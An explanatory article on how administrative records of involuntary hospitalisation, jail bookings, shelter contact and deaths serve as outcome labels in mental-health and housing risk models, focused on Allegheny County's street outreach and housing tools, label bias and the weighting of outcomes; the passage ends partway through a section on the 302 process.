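# Hospitalisation, jail and death records as outcome labels in mental-health risk prediction

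## What a risk model learns from, and what an outcome label is

Public agencies that care for people with severe mental illness rarely have enough places in their intensive programmes. To decide whom to approach first, some now use risk models, statistical programs that use a person's administrative records to score how likely they are to come to serious harm over the next few months or year. Outreach workers and clinicians then review the people with the highest scores. In July 2026, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, started using such a model to find people living on the street for a new psychiatric outreach team.

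The agencies want to predict underlying need, meaning the illness, distress or danger that a service is trying to find, but no database records it. Developers therefore train the models on recorded events, such as involuntary psychiatric admissions, jail bookings and deaths, and hope that the people who have them are mostly the people in need. How far this is true depends on who appears in the records, and equally ill people are not all equally likely to appear there.

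### From past records to a score

Most of these models are supervised: a developer fits them to past cases whose outcome is already known. The developer picks a past date, say 1 January 2024, and gathers what agencies had on file about each person up to that day, such as emergency visits, diagnoses, days since the last jail stay and age. These are the features. The developer then looks at the following year and records a 1 for everyone who had the event and a 0 for everyone who did not. These ones and zeros are the outcome labels. A fitting program searches for the combination of features that best separates the ones from the zeros, and the developer checks the result on people left out of the fitting. Finally, the developer runs the model on current records to give each person a number between 0 and 1 for the coming year. An agency can read this number as a probability or use it only to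 rank people.

The fitting program finds the best predictors of whatever is in the label column, and it does not check whether a 1 means what the agency hopes it means. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), following the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, calls what the developer is looking for the "target variable" and the categories it is divided into "class labels". It notes that people roughly agree on which emails are spam, but that in other cases, such as picking out good employees, somebody has to decide what the target is. Identifying a "person in urgent need of psychiatric help" is much more like picking out good employees, because somebody has to decide who counts.

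### Four numbers for judging a model

Suppose a county has records on 10,000 people, and 100 of them go to jail in the following year, so the base rate is 1%. The agency has time to review 200 people, so it picks those with the highest scores, and 40 of them go to jail.

Precision is the share of selected people who have the event. Here it is 40 out of 200, or 20%, which is twenty times the base rate. Recall is the share of people with the event whom the model selected, which is 40 out of 100, or 40%. The other 60 went to jail without appearing on the list. A longer list raises recall and usually lowers precision. With only 100 bookings, the precision of a list of 200 cannot exceed 50%.

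Calibration compares predicted probabilities with what happened. If the 200 people had an average predicted probability of 20%, the model predicted 40 bookings in total. That matches the 40 that occurred, so the model is well calibrated for that group. If the average had been 30%, the model would have predicted 60 bookings, which is too many. A badly calibrated model can still rank people well, because raising every score in proportion leaves the same people on the list in the same order.

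*Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2023) covers a different county model, which helps decide who gets supportive housing. Among people with its top score of 10, 29% had a mental-health inpatient stay, against a baseline of 12%, and this group included 26% of everyone who had such a stay (the recall). For jail bookings, 39% of the top-scoring group were booked, against a baseline of 16%, and the recall was 22%. A model can also raise many alerts and still have low recall. In an outside test cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a widely used hospital model for sepsis raised alerts on 18% of all inpatients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

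### Why agencies use administrative events

Hospitalisation, jail and death have practical advantages as outcome labels. Each event has a date, which a developer needs to separate what came before the outcome from what came after. Hospitals, jails and medical examiners already record these events for their own purposes, so the labels come at almost no cost. Developers can link records from different agencies by name and date of birth. The events are also serious enough that nobody has to argue about whether a death or a forced admission deserves attention.

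An alternative is to ask people directly. Allegheny County used to do this for housing, with a questionnaire that its Department of Human Services' *What is the DHS case competition?* calls time-consuming, distressing to applicants and unreliable. A questionnaire also misses people who won't complete it, so it is a poor way to find those who avoid services.

The drawback of using events as labels is that each one exists because some institution did something. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a model of homelessness in Allegheny County whose label is the use of homelessness services. Its developers call this a proxy, meaning a recorded measure that stands in for something nobody measured. The label misses people who sleep on friends' sofas, in cars or on the street unless they also use a service. The developers argued that this did limited damage because most homeless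 people in the county use a shelter at some point, particularly in winter, and a twelve-month label period always includes a winter. They expected the same label to work worse in a warm climate. Their argument depends on who comes into contact with services in that county, so using the label elsewhere would require a new argument based on local facts.

### Two ways to read a label

A jail booking can go into a model for two quite different reasons.

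One is that jail is itself a harm. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, list job loss and stigma among its effects, and an agency may want to spare people these harms whatever led to the arrest. On this reading, the jail's register is close to a perfect measure of that harm. An unfair arrest doesn't make the label wrong, because the booking is still worth preventing.

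The other reason is that a booking may be a sign of something else, for instance that a person is very ill and treatment has broken down. The agency then wants to predict the illness, and the booking is a proxy for it. In that case it matters a great deal how people come to be booked, because a person who is as ill as someone who was booked, but whose family keeps them indoors or who lives where police seldom patrol, is labelled 0.

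In the numerical example, suppose that 300 of the 10,000 people have a severe psychiatric crisis during the year. The jail books 60 of them, along with 40 people who are not in crisis. The recording rate, the share of people with a given level of need who have the recorded event, is then 60 out of 300, or 20%. Even though the base rate, precision, recall and calibration are all known, the number of people in crisis among the 200 on the agency's list could be anywhere from 0 to 200.

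A label can be a sound measure of harm but a poor sign of need, and an agency can learn little about the second use from an evaluation that supports the first. The same is true of deaths. Involuntary hospitalisation is harder to interpret, since it takes away a person's liberty but may also be when they finally receive care. Agencies can treat outcomes both as harms and as signs of need. For example, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Introducing the Allegheny County Street Stabilization Team* (2026) describes three of the outreach model's four labels as proxies, while the team's mission is to serve people at high risk of severe adverse outcomes.

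### The cost label in health care

A well-known example of a label that was sound on one reading but not the other comes from general medicine. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme offering dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. At the hospital studied, patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their own doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

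The model used a year of insurance claims, without race, to predict its label, the patient's total medical costs in the next year. The researchers had the scores, claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could compare the scores with both cost and health.

The model predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the figures stayed close at every level of risk. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. Their blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function were also worse. Their costs were still similar because Black patients generated about $1,801 less in cost per year than White patients with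 the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, and the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to lower trust in doctors and doctors' own bias. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore give a Black patient a lower risk score than an equally sick White patient.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

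They also trained three new models on the same data and features, changing only the label. The table shows what the 3% of patients each model ranked highest accounted for.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits, hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
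| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of the three would have been defensible by the usual measures of performance, but the Black share nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Review by doctors did not make up the difference. Patients who actually enrolled were 19.2% Black, against 18.3% if the programme had picked at random among people with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The manufacturer reproduced the researchers' results on 3.7 million patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

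The replacement label also has a weakness, because a chronic condition enters the record only when a clinician diagnoses it. Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year compared with 4.94), so their records may well understate their illness. If so, the true gap was larger than 26.3%.

The programme was partly meant to save money. Cost was a reasonable label for that purpose, and the model was fair by that standard. But cost failed as a measure of illness because the gap between spending and illness differed by race. This is label bias, the error that arises when a label departs from underlying need by different amounts in different groups.

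### Work on label choice since 2019

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, examine decision dependency, in which past decisions change the outcomes that end up in the data. A patient who got intensive care and stayed out of hospital has a 0 in the label column, and a model fitted to that column will rate similar patients as low-risk. The model then passes over the people who respond best to help. A street team's past successes would likewise keep similar people off its future list.

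Y is the recorded outcome, X the features, and T is 1 for people who received the service and 0 for those who did not. Ordinary training estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under whatever services people happened to get. The agency wants E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome without the service. The developer can estimate this by training only on untreated people, because E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0] if no unrecorded factor influenced both who got the service and how they fared, and if some people with each set of features went without it. The first condition is hard to believe where caseworkers choose clients after meeting them.

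Zhang and Coston tested whether language models, which analysts increasingly use to write such code, handle this unprompted. They mostly did not. In the child-welfare and health-care tasks, none of the first set of models did so without a hint. Five newer models did so in 23% of their child-welfare answers and 2% of their health-care answers. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, nearly all the code was right. Human analysts can also overlook the choice of label. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts picked whichever outcome measure their AI assistant had been randomly told to favour.

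### Unrepresentative samples and poorly measured features

People often blame a model's unfairness on an unrepresentative training sample, in which some group is scarce or missing. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite speech-recognition systems that made twice as many errors for Black speakers, probably because the training recordings included too few of them. More data from the underrepresented group will usually help, but it won't reduce label bias, because the new records have the same distorted labels.

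*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of underrepresenting a group and mislabelling its members by introducing each fault into seven standard research datasets. With chest X-rays, the gap in recall between men and women started at 1 percentage point. Removing all women from the training data raised it to 6 points. Keeping the women but marking a fifth of their positive cases as negative raised it to 9, and mislabelling all their positive cases raised it to 48. Two of the datasets, on reoffending and employment, showed no significant change even when every positive label in the affected group was flipped. The features in those two datasets revealed little about group membership, and the paper found that label errors do most damage where features reveal it clearly, as detailed administrative records probably do. The tests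 also treat the datasets' original labels as correct, which is doubtful for reoffending.

Features can be wrong, incomplete or missing even when the label is sound. Allegheny County's data, for instance, can lack care that a private insurer paid for, so a person with years of treatment may appear to have no treatment history. Checking calibration by group tends to reveal this sort of error. In Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' example, a diabetes model without race as a feature gave some people an estimated risk of 1%, but the actual rate among them was about 0.5% for White patients and 1.6% for Asian patients. Adding race to the features corrected the error.

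They then changed the label from the result of a blood test, which the survey gave to everyone, to whether a doctor had ever diagnosed diabetes. Although the model still included race as a feature, it underestimated risk for every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. A model like this can be well calibrated to doctors' diagnoses, in which case checking it against diagnoses would not reveal the error. They found the error only because the survey had tested everyone's blood, and mental-health records have no equivalent test.

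When a label is biased, adding a feature that improves prediction of the label can worsen prediction of the behaviour it stands for. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, consider two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the person living there has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence is more likely to lead to arrest. A model trained on arrests will still give that person the higher score, because they are more likely to be arrested again. In the paper's simulations, adding neighbourhood to the features always improved the prediction of arrests, but it worsened the prediction of behaviour when neighbourhood had only a weak influence on behaviour.

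## How a county turns records into a referral list

To build its street outreach model, Allegheny County had to choose which events to use as labels, which features to include and whose past records to learn from. The model serves the Street Stabilization Team, a pilot with room for 20 to 30 clients. A psychiatrist leads the team, which also has a street nurse, a consulting physician and two social workers. Clients must be homeless adult residents whose severe psychiatric symptoms make them unable or unwilling to use ordinary services.

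Asking clinics is a poor way to find people like this, so the county takes names from outreach and crisis workers who know people on the street, and from a model that produces 100 names a month. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services published the model's design in August 2026, in enough detail to follow a record from the database to the caseworker.

### From 531,269 people to 100 names

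The county keeps a data warehouse that links records from health care, courts, the jail, child welfare, shelters and benefits. To train the model, the developers took the 531,269 people who had contact with the county's human services in the five years before 10 June 2024, with one row of data for each person. They ignored anything older than five years, citing a right to be forgotten, and found that this did not significantly reduce accuracy. They checked whether each of four events happened to each person in the year starting on 10 June 2024.

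Each event has its own model, with its own features. The developers chose the features with Lasso, a statistical method that drops those that add little to a prediction. A feature may be a count of events, their total length, the number of days since the last one, or whether a service is still going on. The involuntary hospitalisation model uses 104 features, 56 of them from mental-health diagnoses and services and only 9 from the courts and jail. The jail model uses 326, of which 148 come from the courts and jail. Demographic features include race, age, gender and education. Each model uses 20 of them, except the overdose model, which uses 2.

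The models are boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the last jail stay ended less than 90 days ago, and gives the same prediction to everyone with the same answers. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The jail model adds up 941 trees and the involuntary hospitalisation model 1,179. The method can pick up combinations of features, such as a recent eviction from a shelter together with a missed prescription, without anyone specifying them.

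Each month the county runs the four models on current records and combines their predictions into a composite score. It considers only people who have a record of homelessness and are not already in intensive psychiatric treatment, supportive housing or similar programmes. The 100 with the highest scores form the list. More than two-thirds of them appear again the next month, so the county expects to list 250 to 300 different people in a year.

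Neither the team's staff nor clients ever see the scores. A caseworker and a clinician review every name, whichever source it came from, using hospital records, shelter records and conversations with colleagues. A small language model also turns the county's data about the person into a plain-text summary. Its instructions discourage inferences and recommendations. A larger model that the county used to check 5,000 summaries flagged 1.1% of them for changing the meaning of an event. After a psychiatric screening, the team decides by consensus whom to enrol.

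Reviewers who don't see the score can't defer to it, but they only review people whom the model or a colleague has flagged. The review can therefore remove someone who doesn't belong on the list, but it can't add someone whom both sources missed. The summaries reviewers read also come from the same database as the model's features.

### The four labels

The table gives the county's definition of each label, how often it occurred in the training data and the county's reason for using it.

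| Label | What counts as a 1 in the following year | People with a 1 | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary hospitalisation | An upheld 302 petition | 2,509 (0.47%) | Stands in for people for whom step-down care, the less intensive services below hospital level, is not working |
| Jail booking | A booking at Allegheny County Jail | 5,870 (1.10%) | The intended clients deal with first responders far more than other residents do; a booking stands in for a negative encounter with the criminal-legal system |
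| Shelter or street-outreach contact | Checking into a county shelter, staying in one for at least 60 days, or contact with a street outreach team | 2,515 (0.47%) | Stands in for future homelessness, since the team serves homeless people |
| Fatal overdose | A medical examiner's finding of death by overdose | 338 (0.06%) | Identifies people with a substance use disorder |

Only the first label depends directly on someone's judgement of a person's mental state. A jail booking is itself a negative encounter with the criminal-legal system, but the county's stated reason for using it doesn't establish whether it is also a sign of untreated psychosis. The shelter label measures something the county already requires, since only people with a record of homelessness can reach the list. The overdose label is the furthest from what it stands for, because most people with a substance use disorder do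 not die of it in a given year. The county says it is looking for something to replace or supplement this label because the deaths are so rare.

The county treats the four together as a proxy for severe psychiatric symptoms combined with addiction and a high risk of illness or death. The idea is that a person likely to have several of these events at once is probably very ill, even if no single event shows it.

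The team did not exist in 2024, so the labels reflect help from services that already existed, such as supportive housing, but not from the team. That will change once the county retrains on years when the team was working.

To test the models, the developers split the data into five parts and predicted each part with a model fitted to the other four. This is how the 1,000 people whom each model ranked highest turned out:

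| Model | Had the event | Multiple of the base rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary hospitalisation | 34.7% | 73.5 | 13.8% |
| Jail booking | 62.3% | 56.4 | 10.6% |
| Shelter or street-outreach contact | 70.1% | 148.1 | 27.9% |
| Fatal overdose | 3.3% | 51.9 | 9.8% |

These multiples are so large partly because the comparison group is everyone with any service contact, most of whom were unlikely to be homeless or in jail. Much of the shelter model's multiple of 148 comes from distinguishing people who are already homeless from people who are not. Comparing people on the list with other homeless people is a harder test.

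### Adding four predictions together

The developers converted each prediction into standard normal units before combining them. Someone near the top of the jail model's ranking has roughly a 60% chance of a booking, and someone near the top of the overdose model's ranking has about a 3% chance of dying, so jail would dominate a sum of the raw probabilities. The program sorts each model's predictions into 1,999 quantile bins, which replaces the probability with a rank. It then finds where that rank falls on a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person in the middle of the ranking gets 0, a person who ranks above 97.7% of the others gets 2.0, and one who ranks above 99.9% gets 3.09. The program multiplies each of the person's four scores by the weight for its outcome and adds up the results.

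Leaving the weights aside, suppose one person scores 3.09 on the jail model and 0 on the other three, for a total of 3.09. A second person scores 2.0 on all four, for a total of 8.0. The second person ranks far above the first on the list, although the first is among the people in the county most likely to go to jail.

The order reverses if the two people are ranked by their chance of having at least one of the four events. The first person is in the top 0.1% on the jail model, and 62% of people in roughly the top 0.2% went to jail. The second person is between the top 5% and the top 1% on every model. The county's recall figures imply that about 10.6% of people in that band went to jail, 3.1% had an upheld 302, 2.5% had shelter or outreach contact and 0.5% died of an overdose. Even if nobody had more than one of these events, the second person's chance of having at least one would be only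 about 17%.

The county considered training on a single label, set to 1 for anyone with at least one of the four events. It decided against this because such a model would only approximate the chance of at least one event happening. The composite score comes closer to finding people who have several. That is a reasonable preference for a team meant to help people whose problems span the jail, the hospital and the street, but it means the score is not a probability.

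Using ranks also exaggerates the differences between people at low risk. Moving from the middle of the jail ranking to the 86th percentile adds 1.08 to a person's total, although the person is still among the 95% of the population of whom only about 0.3% went to jail. Moving from the 97.7th percentile to the 99.9th adds almost the same amount, 1.09, but raises the person's risk from around one in ten to about six in ten.

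### How the list performs

People at the top of the actual list have much worse outcomes than the second person in that example, because they are homeless and rank extremely high on more than one model. The table compares them with all homeless residents who meet the county's filters. The last two columns come from a test in which the county ran its referral process for each month of 2024 and compared the results with those of a simple rule.

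| Event in the following year | All eligible homeless people | Top 100 | Model, 12 monthly lists | Simple rule, 12 monthly lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jail booking | 16.4% | 63.0% | 65.2% | 46.4% |
| Shelter or street-outreach contact | 40.8% | 68.0% | 70.4% | 45.9% |
| Involuntary hospitalisation | 4.1% | 23.0% | 23.0% | 16.3% |
| Fatal overdose | 0.5% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| At least one of the four | 48.4% | 89.0% | 89.8% | 70.0% |

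Of the top 100 people, 68 had shelter contact, 63 were jailed, 23 were involuntarily hospitalised and 3 died of an overdose. Since 89 had at least one event of any kind, at least 42 must have had both shelter contact and jail. The rarer events are more concentrated on the list. Compared with other homeless people, the rate of overdose deaths is 6 times as high, involuntary hospitalisation 5.6 times, jail 3.8 times and shelter contact 1.7 times.

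The 89% figure is weaker evidence about illness than it seems, because almost half of all eligible homeless people have at least one of the four events, usually through using a shelter or meeting an outreach worker. The county's summary gives the share for people on the list as more than 90%, slightly above the figure in its table. Allegheny County DHS's web page *The Street Stabilization Team (SST)* gives 91% for the top 100, along with 24% for involuntary hospitalisation and 69% for shelter contact. This section uses the report's figures.

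The simple rule picked any eligible person who, in the previous year, had contact with the shelter system, a jail booking, a claim for substance-use treatment and a claim for mental-health care. The model beat it on every outcome. The report gives the rule's referral count as 1,885 in some places and 1,185 in others, but the smaller number fits the rest of the results. The county reports a 206.1% improvement over the rule in predicting overdose deaths, which matches 31 deaths among the model's 1,200 referrals and 10 among the rule's 1,185. No whole number of deaths among 1,885 referrals gives that percentage.

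Those 31 are referrals, not people. The model's 1,200 referrals covered 284 individuals, and someone who was on the list for five months before dying is counted five times. The apparent threefold advantage in finding overdose deaths may therefore come from only a few people.

The comparison calls for caution for two further reasons. The rule is a yes-or-no filter and cannot rank people, so a rule that ranked them by, say, the number of bookings and psychiatric emergency visits might come closer to the model. The county also says it tested the four separate models on people left out of the fitting, but it does not say this about the monthly lists. The year of outcomes used to fit the models overlaps with the follow-up year of every list. If the fitting included some of the same outcomes, the results would look better than they will in practice.

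Recall is low because the list is short: the monthly lists included 8.7% of the cases in which an eligible person went on to have at least one of the events. Together with the other figures, this implies around 2,100 eligible people each month, from which the county takes 100 and the team enrols 20 to 30. With so few places, only the very top of the composite's ranking matters, but a small change in how the composite adds up the four outcomes could replace many of the people there.

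### The Allegheny Housing Assessment

The county had combined unlike outcomes before, in the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which has ranked homeless people for supportive and short-term subsidised housing since August 2020. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020) explains how the tool's developers chose the original labels. They wanted to predict either long-term homelessness or the harm it causes, but the county's records contain neither. About 85% of the people who asked for housing and didn't get it never appeared in a shelter or with an outreach team in the next year, and nobody could tell how many had found a home.

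The developers therefore used events that might indicate harm. They chose psychiatric inpatient stays as a sign of undertreated mental illness, frequent emergency visits for physical health crises, jail bookings for involvement with the criminal justice system, and use of addiction services for substance abuse. They warned that people who use services may be at less risk than people who don't, such as someone with no transport to the emergency room. As a check, they looked at deaths from any cause, which they had not used in training. The highest-scoring tenth of people on each of the psychiatric, emergency and jail models were 1.8 to 2.6 times as likely to die within a year as everyone else. For the addiction model the ratio was 1.5, and the margin of error included no difference. They dropped that label because of this result and because they saw addiction treatment as partly a good sign.

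They also rejected a single model for "any of these events", because emergency visits were the most common event and would have decided who got priority. Each of the three remaining models scored people from 1 to 20. For each model, a person received 5 points for a score of 20, 4 for 18 or 19, 3 for 15 to 17, 2 for 10 to 14 and 1 for 5 to 9. They then converted the total into a final score from 1 to 10. As in the street model, fairly high scores on all three models counted for more than an extreme score on one. Someone with 15 on all three got 9 points, while someone with 20 on jail and very low scores on the other two got 5.

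Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) describes the current version, in use since August 2025. This version has a fourth label, any shelter stay or street-outreach contact in the following year, which makes up half of the score. The other three labels, psychiatric stays, emergency visits and jail, make up a sixth each. Under the new points scheme, a top score on homelessness is worth 15 points, as much as top scores on the other three combined.

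This version handles past decisions more carefully than the street model does. Because the county had used the old scores to allocate housing, the developers trained only on people who did not get it, and gave more weight to those who resembled the people who did. They also fitted the psychiatric and emergency models only to people enrolled in Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes, because the county cannot see these events for anyone else. Without that restriction, everyone outside Medicaid would have been labelled 0 for these outcomes, whatever their health.

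The county's figures in the table show what is lost when the outcomes are combined. For each event, the table gives the share of people who had it, first among the tenth ranked highest by that event's model, then among those with a combined score of 10.

| Event in the following year | All applicants | Top tenth on the event's own model | Combined score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric inpatient stay | 12% | 48% | 29% |
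| Four or more emergency visits | 24% | 72% | 46% |
| Jail booking | 16% | 58% | 39% |
| Shelter or street-outreach contact | 32% | 65% | 58% |

Precision falls for every outcome, but least for homelessness, which has half the weight. The loss is this large because the four models pick out different people. A standard measure of this is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the event scores higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The jail model has an AUC of 0.83 for jail but only 0.63 for psychiatric stays, and the homelessness model has an AUC of 0.55 for psychiatric stays. These results suggest that the four events mostly reflect different things, at least among people who have already asked for housing. If they were all signs of one underlying need, a model that predicted one of them well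 should predict the others fairly well too.

Changing the mix of labels also changes who gets help. Men who apply are more likely than women to have later shelter or outreach contact (38% against 26%), so adding that label cut the share of women among single people with a score of 10 from 30% to 23%. Among families whose scores made housing likely, the share headed by women fell from 83% to 71%. Eticas, a consultancy the county had hired to audit the first version, had already found that it slightly underprotected women. The county concluded that the update does not substantially shift the allocation of housing, which fits the figures for race much better than those for sex. The new version was also no better at finding people at risk of death. Of those scoring 8 to 10, 4.4% died within a year, compared with 4.5% under the old version.

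The county's documents are inconsistent about whether the current model uses race. The methodology report lists race and ethnicity among the candidate features, and each of the four models kept at least 25 of the 30 demographic features. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), published the same month, states that the model uses age and gender but not race. The 2020 version did not use race. The FAQs also confirm that, unlike with the street model, housing staff see the score, and it goes to housing providers with the referral. Staff can ask for a case discussion if the score doesn't fit what a person has told them.

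### Did the housing score narrow the racial gap?

Before 2020 the county ranked people with the VI-SPDAT, a national questionnaire that includes questions about drug use, risky behaviour and past violence. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened when the county replaced it. The researchers used 6,542 assessments of single adults between January 2018 and March 2022, and calculated the new score for the earlier cases as well.

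Black applicants scored lower than White applicants on the questionnaire (7.5 against 8.4 on a scale of 1 to 16) but slightly higher on the new score (7.1 against 6.6 on a scale of 1 to 10). Decisions then followed the new score much more closely than before, but the gap in who got help did not close. Enrolment with a housing provider rose from 17.6% to 23.3% among White applicants and from 14.5% to 19.5% among Black applicants.

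Much of the remaining gap came from people whom the county could not score properly. When someone has too little history in the database, staff ask a shorter set of questions from the old questionnaire, and the county uses the higher of that score and the automated one. Staff did this for 24.5% of White applicants and 11.8% of Black applicants, mainly because White applicants had thinner records. Among those assessed this way, 30.0% of White and 15.4% of Black applicants enrolled. There were only 399 such assessments, and differences in eligibility, such as how long a person had been homeless, explain part of the gap. Among people with only the automated score, the researchers found no significant difference by race.

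This is the best evidence available on the housing score's racial effects, but it isn't fully independent. One of the four researchers led the development of the score and another advised on its methods, as they state in the paper. The pandemic also changed housing policy at about the same time. The study tests whether Black and White applicants with the same score get the same treatment, not whether they have the same need. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare need in their study of the cost label because they had medical records to set against the scores. Cheng and colleagues had no separate measure of need, so their results would not show whether jail or hospital labels misstate need by race.

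For places in residential mental-health programmes, the county uses a third combination, which includes only the psychiatric and emergency models and leaves out jail and homelessness, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. This suggests that the county does not regard a jail booking as a general sign of psychiatric need. It includes bookings where a service aims partly to keep people out of jail, or is meant for people who often end up there.

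### Counting whichever event comes first

*The Impact of Medication Non-adherence on Adverse Outcomes* (Noroozizadeh, Welle and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon University study, followed 6,827 Allegheny County adults with schizophrenia for up to eight years after their first recorded antipsychotic prescription. It combined death, involuntary hospitalisation and jail booking into one outcome, the time until whichever came first. Pim Welle, of the county's human services department, is also an author of the street team report.

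The researchers examined whether people who stop taking their medication have an adverse event sooner. They counted a month as non-adherent if a person's prescriptions covered ten days or fewer. Most of their methods linked non-adherence to a first event roughly one to four months earlier. They present this as an association, since people who stop their medication may differ in other ways.

To allow for such differences, they used five risk scores that the county supplied for each person, covering death, jail, shelter entry, involuntary hospitalisation and overdose in the next 12 months. The scores came from simpler models than the street team's, but they cover the same four outcomes plus death from any cause. For people with schizophrenia, the jail score had an AUC of 0.88, the involuntary hospitalisation score 0.75 and the death score 0.74. Leaving out the scores increased the estimated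 effect of non-adherence, which suggests they capture some of the differences between people who take their medication and people who don't.

Using the first event as the outcome requires no explicit weights, but events that are common or happen early count for more. In the first year, 595 people had an involuntary hospitalisation as their first event, 434 had a jail booking and 100 died. Deaths made up 9% of first events that year but 18% over the whole follow-up, while the jail share fell from 38% to 29%. The mix of outcomes therefore depends on the length of follow-up. This definition also ignores later events, so a person who spends one night in jail in March and dies in June counts only as a jail booking.

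The researchers name separating the events as an important next step and explain why it is hard. A hospitalisation and a jail booking can fall in the same month, and the data don't show which came first. Both can happen repeatedly, but neither can happen after a death. Standard methods for estimating causes from this kind of data don't handle all of these problems together. Until someone solves this, the study can show that missed medication is associated with a bad event happening sooner, but not whether that event is more likely to be a hospital stay, an arrest or a death.

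### What the weights assume

All three ways of combining outcomes weight them relative to one another. In the housing score, the county explicitly chose to count homelessness three times as much as jail. In the schizophrenia study, a booking counts as much as a death if it comes first. In the street model, one standard normal unit counts the same for every outcome, apart from the adjustment for overdose.

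The street model's developers wrote that they could not simply add the predictions because rare events, such as deaths, may be more severe than common ones, such as homelessness. They standardised the predictions instead. This stops common events from swamping rare ones, but a move up the overdose ranking still counts as much as an equal move up the shelter ranking, however much worse it is to die than to stay in a shelter.

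The developers' only deliberate departure from treating the four outcomes equally was to reduce the influence of the overdose model, because it had only 338 deaths to learn from and overestimated the risk. That is a sensible way to treat a noisy prediction, since giving the model more weight might have filled the list with people it had ranked highly by chance. But it means the most serious of the four outcomes has less influence on who gets help because there was so little data on it. If an agency judged an overdose death to be 50 times as bad as a jail booking, the 3 deaths expected among the top 100 would count for more than twice as much as the 63 bookings.

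The county mentions that future work could instead weight the outcomes with methods from health economics, which put a monetary value on a life saved or count the years of healthy life lost to illness or death. For now, it argues that its method does its job because it already finds people at high risk of all four outcomes. The results support the claim that it finds these people, but they can't show that it balances the outcomes correctly. Each column covers a single outcome, except the "at least one" column, which counts a night in a shelter the same as a death.

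Health economics would also answer only part of the question, because its methods measure how harmful each event is. The county describes its labels mainly as signs of untreated illness, so their weights should reflect how strongly each event indicates illness, which can be a very different number. A fatal overdose is the worst of the four harms, while a shelter stay that does little harm in itself might be a better or worse sign of psychosis than a jail booking. A value-of-life calculation would therefore not give the county the weights it needs. It would have to compare the events with a separate assessment of how ill people are.

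The county has done a little of this informally. The developers first looked for combinations that raised the share of top-ranked people with at least one event. They then reviewed the resulting lists with practitioners from homelessness services, street medicine, psychiatry and crisis response to choose the final models and filters. Clinical judgement therefore entered the design, but the county has published no measure of illness that could be used to check the weights. The composite also lets one outcome make up for another, so a person with repeated psychotic crises can have the same total as a person with repeated drug arrests and shelter stays. Only the reviewers, who work without the scores, can tell the two apart.

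## Involuntary hospitalisation as a label

An upheld 302 petition comes closest to a clinical finding of the four events in the street model, because a doctor has examined the person and decided that mental illness makes them a danger to themselves or others. Section 302 of Pennsylvania's Mental Health Procedures Act of 1976 lets a hospital hold such a person without consent. Welle, Montana and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Allegheny County’s Involuntary Hospitalization (302) Program*, counted about 4,800 petitions a year in the county, of which doctors upheld about 3,700. Whether a seriously ill person is among those 3,700 depends on the decisions of several people, the last of whom is the doctor.

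### From a phone call to a 1

A relative or neighbour who sees a person threaten or attempt harm can start the process by ringing a county hotline and describing what happened to an official called a delegate. The delegate authorises the petition if the account seems to meet the legal test. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that delegates authorise petitions in 84% of calls. Calls reach delegates more or less at random, yet among the 27 delegates who had handled at least 100 calls, the share authorised ranged from 73% to 95%. Police officers and physicians can authorise a petition themselves.

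Police then take the person to a hospital emergency department, where a physician must examine them within two hours. The petition lists one or more of four grounds: danger to others, attempted suicide, self-mutilation or inability to care for oneself. If the physician upholds the petition, the hospital can hold the person for up to five days. Otherwise the person goes home, usually with a referral to voluntary outpatient care.

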